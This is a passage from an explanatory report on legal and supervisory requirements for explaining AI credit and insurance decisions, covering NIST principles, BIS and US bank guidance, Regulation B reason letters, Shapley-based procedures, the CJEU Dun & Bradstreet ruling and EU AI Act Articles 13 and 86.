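An explanation can meet the accuracy principle by correctly reflecting either the reason for the output or the system's process, and the definition of "process" includes documentation and information about the data used to develop the system. An accurate account of how a bank collected its training data might therefore qualify, although it would not explain why an applicant scored 45.

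NIST's report covers both self-interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, and its principles allow both. A post-hoc explanation easily meets the first principle and can meet the second if it is well worded. It is hard to establish whether it meets the third because, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, researchers are still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy.

The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. A program that identifies birds, for example, should not name a species when given a picture of an apple. Explanation methods that blank out features can conflict with this principle because they deliberately run the model on inputs it was not designed for. A bank using such a method could break the principle when explaining a decision, even if it followed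 the principle when making it.

### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors want explanations because a bank that does not understand a model may not notice when the model starts to misjudge risks. In *Managing explanations*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed supervisors' guidelines on the risks of using models. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability by name, but most implied it, for instance where supervisors expected a bank's board to understand its models well enough to challenge them.

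Authorities also define explainability differently. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could satisfy the British definition with a simple but false explanation of the model unless the supervisor also checked that the explanation was accurate.

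Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn supervisors that explanations may be unfaithful, unstable or misleadingly plausible, and that no universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct. The rules can also be hard to apply to models that banks buy. In a British survey they cite, half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

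The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gave more specific advice in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It said supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially when a system materially affects customers or the insurer's solvency. Insurers could allow a complex system only if it is used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, insurers could consider simpler models instead. This comes close to Rudin's position, except that the advice makes simpler models optional.

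One of the association's examples shows how an explanation can be clear but misunderstood. An insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that her premium was influenced 40% by her driving history, 30% by her type of vehicle and 20% by her location. If her premium is £700, the average is £500, and SHAP uses the average as its baseline, the percentages divide up the extra £200, so her driving history accounts for £80. If she did not know about the baseline, she might reasonably take 40% of the whole premium and conclude that her driving history cost her £280.

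Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are open to relaxing the requirement to explain. As a first step, supervisors could ask a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs. A bolder step would be to permit some complex models that do not fully meet the supervisor's standard of explainability, provided they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the shortfall in explainability is limited.

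The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of the model's stability, monitoring of its outputs, human oversight, and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a bank used such a model to calculate how much capital it must hold, the supervisor could restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the result. (These are the views of the paper's authors and not necessarily those of the BIS.)

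The performance condition is hard to meet if supervisors enforce it. On the FICO loan data, none of the black boxes would have qualified, because logistic regression did at least as well as all of them. Where a complex model does qualify, the safeguards may protect the bank from losses, but they do not explain the decision to the customer. For example, monitoring might show that a model predicts defaults well across a million applicants without showing why any one of them was refused.

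### The American bank guidance of 2026

American bank regulators have since moved further from requiring explanations. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Regulators can still act if a bank breaks the law or behaves unsafely because it managed a model poorly.

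The guidance covers how banks should develop, use, validate and govern models, and its sections on these subjects never use the word "explainability". The closest passage is about checking whether a model's design is sound. There, the Federal Reserve suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. A bank could choose benchmarking, which compares one model with others and need not explain any of them. The guidance therefore does not require an explanation, faithful or not, though it does treat complexity as increasing a model's risk.

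The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

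The same bulletin withdrew a 2021 handbook for bank examiners, less than a year after Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their paper. According to the paper, the handbook required someone to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. This was one of the more explicit statements on explainability that they found.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Applicants refused credit in the United States have a stronger right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns somebody down to give the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the regulation says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

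The law requires a lender's stated reasons to be faithful to the actual basis of its decision, partly to discourage discrimination. A lender that could give any believable reason could refuse someone because of her race and blame her credit history. The law is also meant to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors, so the reasons must be useful to them. But a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough.

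The regulation does not prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples, and they can produce different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and has a pass mark of 60:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
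| Credit history | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 66 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on credit history (by 10 points) when compared with people who only just passed, but on income (by 12 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison, and both accurately describe the same scores.

### One bank's procedure

A complex model may have no separate points for each factor, so a lender needs another way to rank them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors.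 The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this selects the same reasons as a version of the faithfulness correlation test, in which the score should fall further as more of the named factors are replaced. A bank that checked its letters with that version, using the same reference profile, would therefore always pass. The check could catch a programming error but could not show that the bank had chosen a suitable standard of faithfulness.

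By law, a reason the lender gives must be a factor that its model actually scored. This seems to rule out conditional Shapley values, which can assign a contribution to a feature the model never uses. The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this problem by replacing the applicant's values directly with those of the reference profile, so an unused factor's contribution is zero.

Which reference profile to use is less settled. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it should be close to the standard for approval, because the letter explains why the bank refused an application it might have approved. One of the two official examples makes this comparison, which also shows applicants where they fell short. The researchers at Wells Fargo allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger one, with a favourable value (the 75th percentile) for every feature. There is a good case for a profile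 near the approval standard, but the law does not require one, because the other official example compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

The law also leaves open how to rank factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher score means a greater risk of default. A short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the file.

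| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter limited to two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors alone would improve the score more. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it, defeating one of its purposes.

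Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one would solve this problem but create another. If the extra 4 points applied when either factor was present, correcting only one would change nothing, as in the OR loan model, so neither would appear in the letter. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not help, because it doesn't define how to divide a joint effect between factors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it, and that its mathematical properties alone are not enough.

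A post-hoc method can meet the American requirement if the factors it names actually affected the score. A lender can show that a factor did so by changing it and running the model again. Showing that one factor mattered more than another is much harder, but a lender needs that ranking to identify the "principal" reasons.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It issued another in 2023 on the notices that state these reasons. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In 2026, a final rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. The ban on deliberately treating people differently remains,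 and lenders using neural networks must still give reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so.

### The European ruling on credit scores

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

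Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, recounts that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a woman meaningful information. The city of Vienna then had to enforce an order requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to produce her credit score, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* puts it. This led another Austrian court to ask the CJEU how much the company had to reveal.

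The CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company owes this explanation instead of the algorithm itself, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Lucie's bank showed her every number in its network, which gave her something close to the algorithm instead of an explanation.

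The CJEU's ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires an explanation that people can understand, and its purpose implies that the explanation must also be true. If a company tells a customer that her address counted against her when the real cause was an unpaid bill, she will challenge the wrong thing. The summary at the head of the ruling lists verification of the information provided among its subjects, so accuracy was also at issue. Companies that claim a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the system.

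Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough depends on how literally one reads a requirement to describe the procedure. SHAP scores or a counterfactual might show which data affected a customer's result and help her contest it, but they could not show whether the company had calculated an income shortfall or looked up a memorised figure for her postcode. She may seldom need to know this if the test is whether she can challenge the result. A court that insisted on knowing the steps the system followed would need evidence from inside the model or from the people who built it.

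### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists stand-alone systems of this kind, including those that assess creditworthiness or help to recruit staff. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank or an employer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use. The article does not require the system to be understandable to the person affected. It also does not require an interpretable model, so a provider could try to comply by using a post-hoc tool, as long as the tool really helped the bank or employer to interpret the output.

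Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of any system listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

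The article requires an understandable explanation of the decision rather than the model. It does not mention accuracy, although an explanation that misstated the system's role could hardly be meaningful. A bank might explain that a loan officer saw a score of 45 and gave it heavy weight, and that missed payments were the main concern. A post-hoc method could identify that concern. The bank might even comply without describing how the model reached 45, if the score itself counted as one of the main elements of the decision. The wording doesn't specify how much of the model's process the explanation must cover.

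The bank depends on the provider for much of what it can tell the applicant. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the bank builds its explanation from information in the provider's instructions under Article 13. The guide also notes that Article 86 covers decisions in which a person takes part, unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which is limited to those made without human involvement.

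### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act as a whole became applicable on August 2, 2026, but the EU had already postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744, 2026) moved these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, with one minor exception, so Article 13, which is in Section 2, does not yet apply. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone, so according to the official text it has applied since August 2, 2026.

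The Article 86 right may not yet help anyone in practice, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists systems for assessing creditworthiness. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish final ones.

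A bigger obstacle is the exemption for existing systems, which the new regulation rewrote. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the Chapter III duties begin to apply, which for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts banks from Article 86 for every credit-scoring system they use today, and the exemption will last beyond 2027 for each system unless its design changes significantly. The law firm Cobalt notes that the regulation does not clarify what counts as a substantial change.

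A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the regulation's preamble presents it partly as a way to give providers more time, while Article 86 binds the organisations that use their systems. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. If an automated system refuses someone credit, that person has a firmer claim under the GDPR, which the AI Act expressly leaves unaffected. But if a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant may have to wait for a court to decide whether Article 86 already protects her.
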